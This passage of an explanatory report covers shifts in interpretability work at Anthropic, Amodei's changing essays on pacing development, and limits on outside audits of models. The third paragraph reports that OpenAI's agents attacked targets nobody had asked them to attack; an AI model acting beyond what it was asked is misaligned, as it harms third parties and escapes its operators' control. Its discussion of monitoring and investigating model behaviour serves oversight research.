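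Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, but now prioritises work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on "what contextual factors drove its decisions". Context attribution is meant to answer the second question, which in an investigation concerns a few actions that someone has already identified.

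Amodei's position has also changed. His April 2025 essay described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. It set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though he was willing to bet only that a true "MRI for AI" would arrive within 5 to 10 years. According to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, still treated mechanistic interpretability as a way to manage the risk.

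By September 2026, Amodei was arguing for slower development. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for the change. AI systems are now helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei still thinks his company needs more time, even though it has all the access that white-box optimists describe.

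Most outsiders don't have that access. Ball quotes Amodei admitting that, however long Anthropic's reports on its models are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The essay gives this as a reason to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator without access to the model that acted cannot run any of the audits in the budget on it, whatever they cost.
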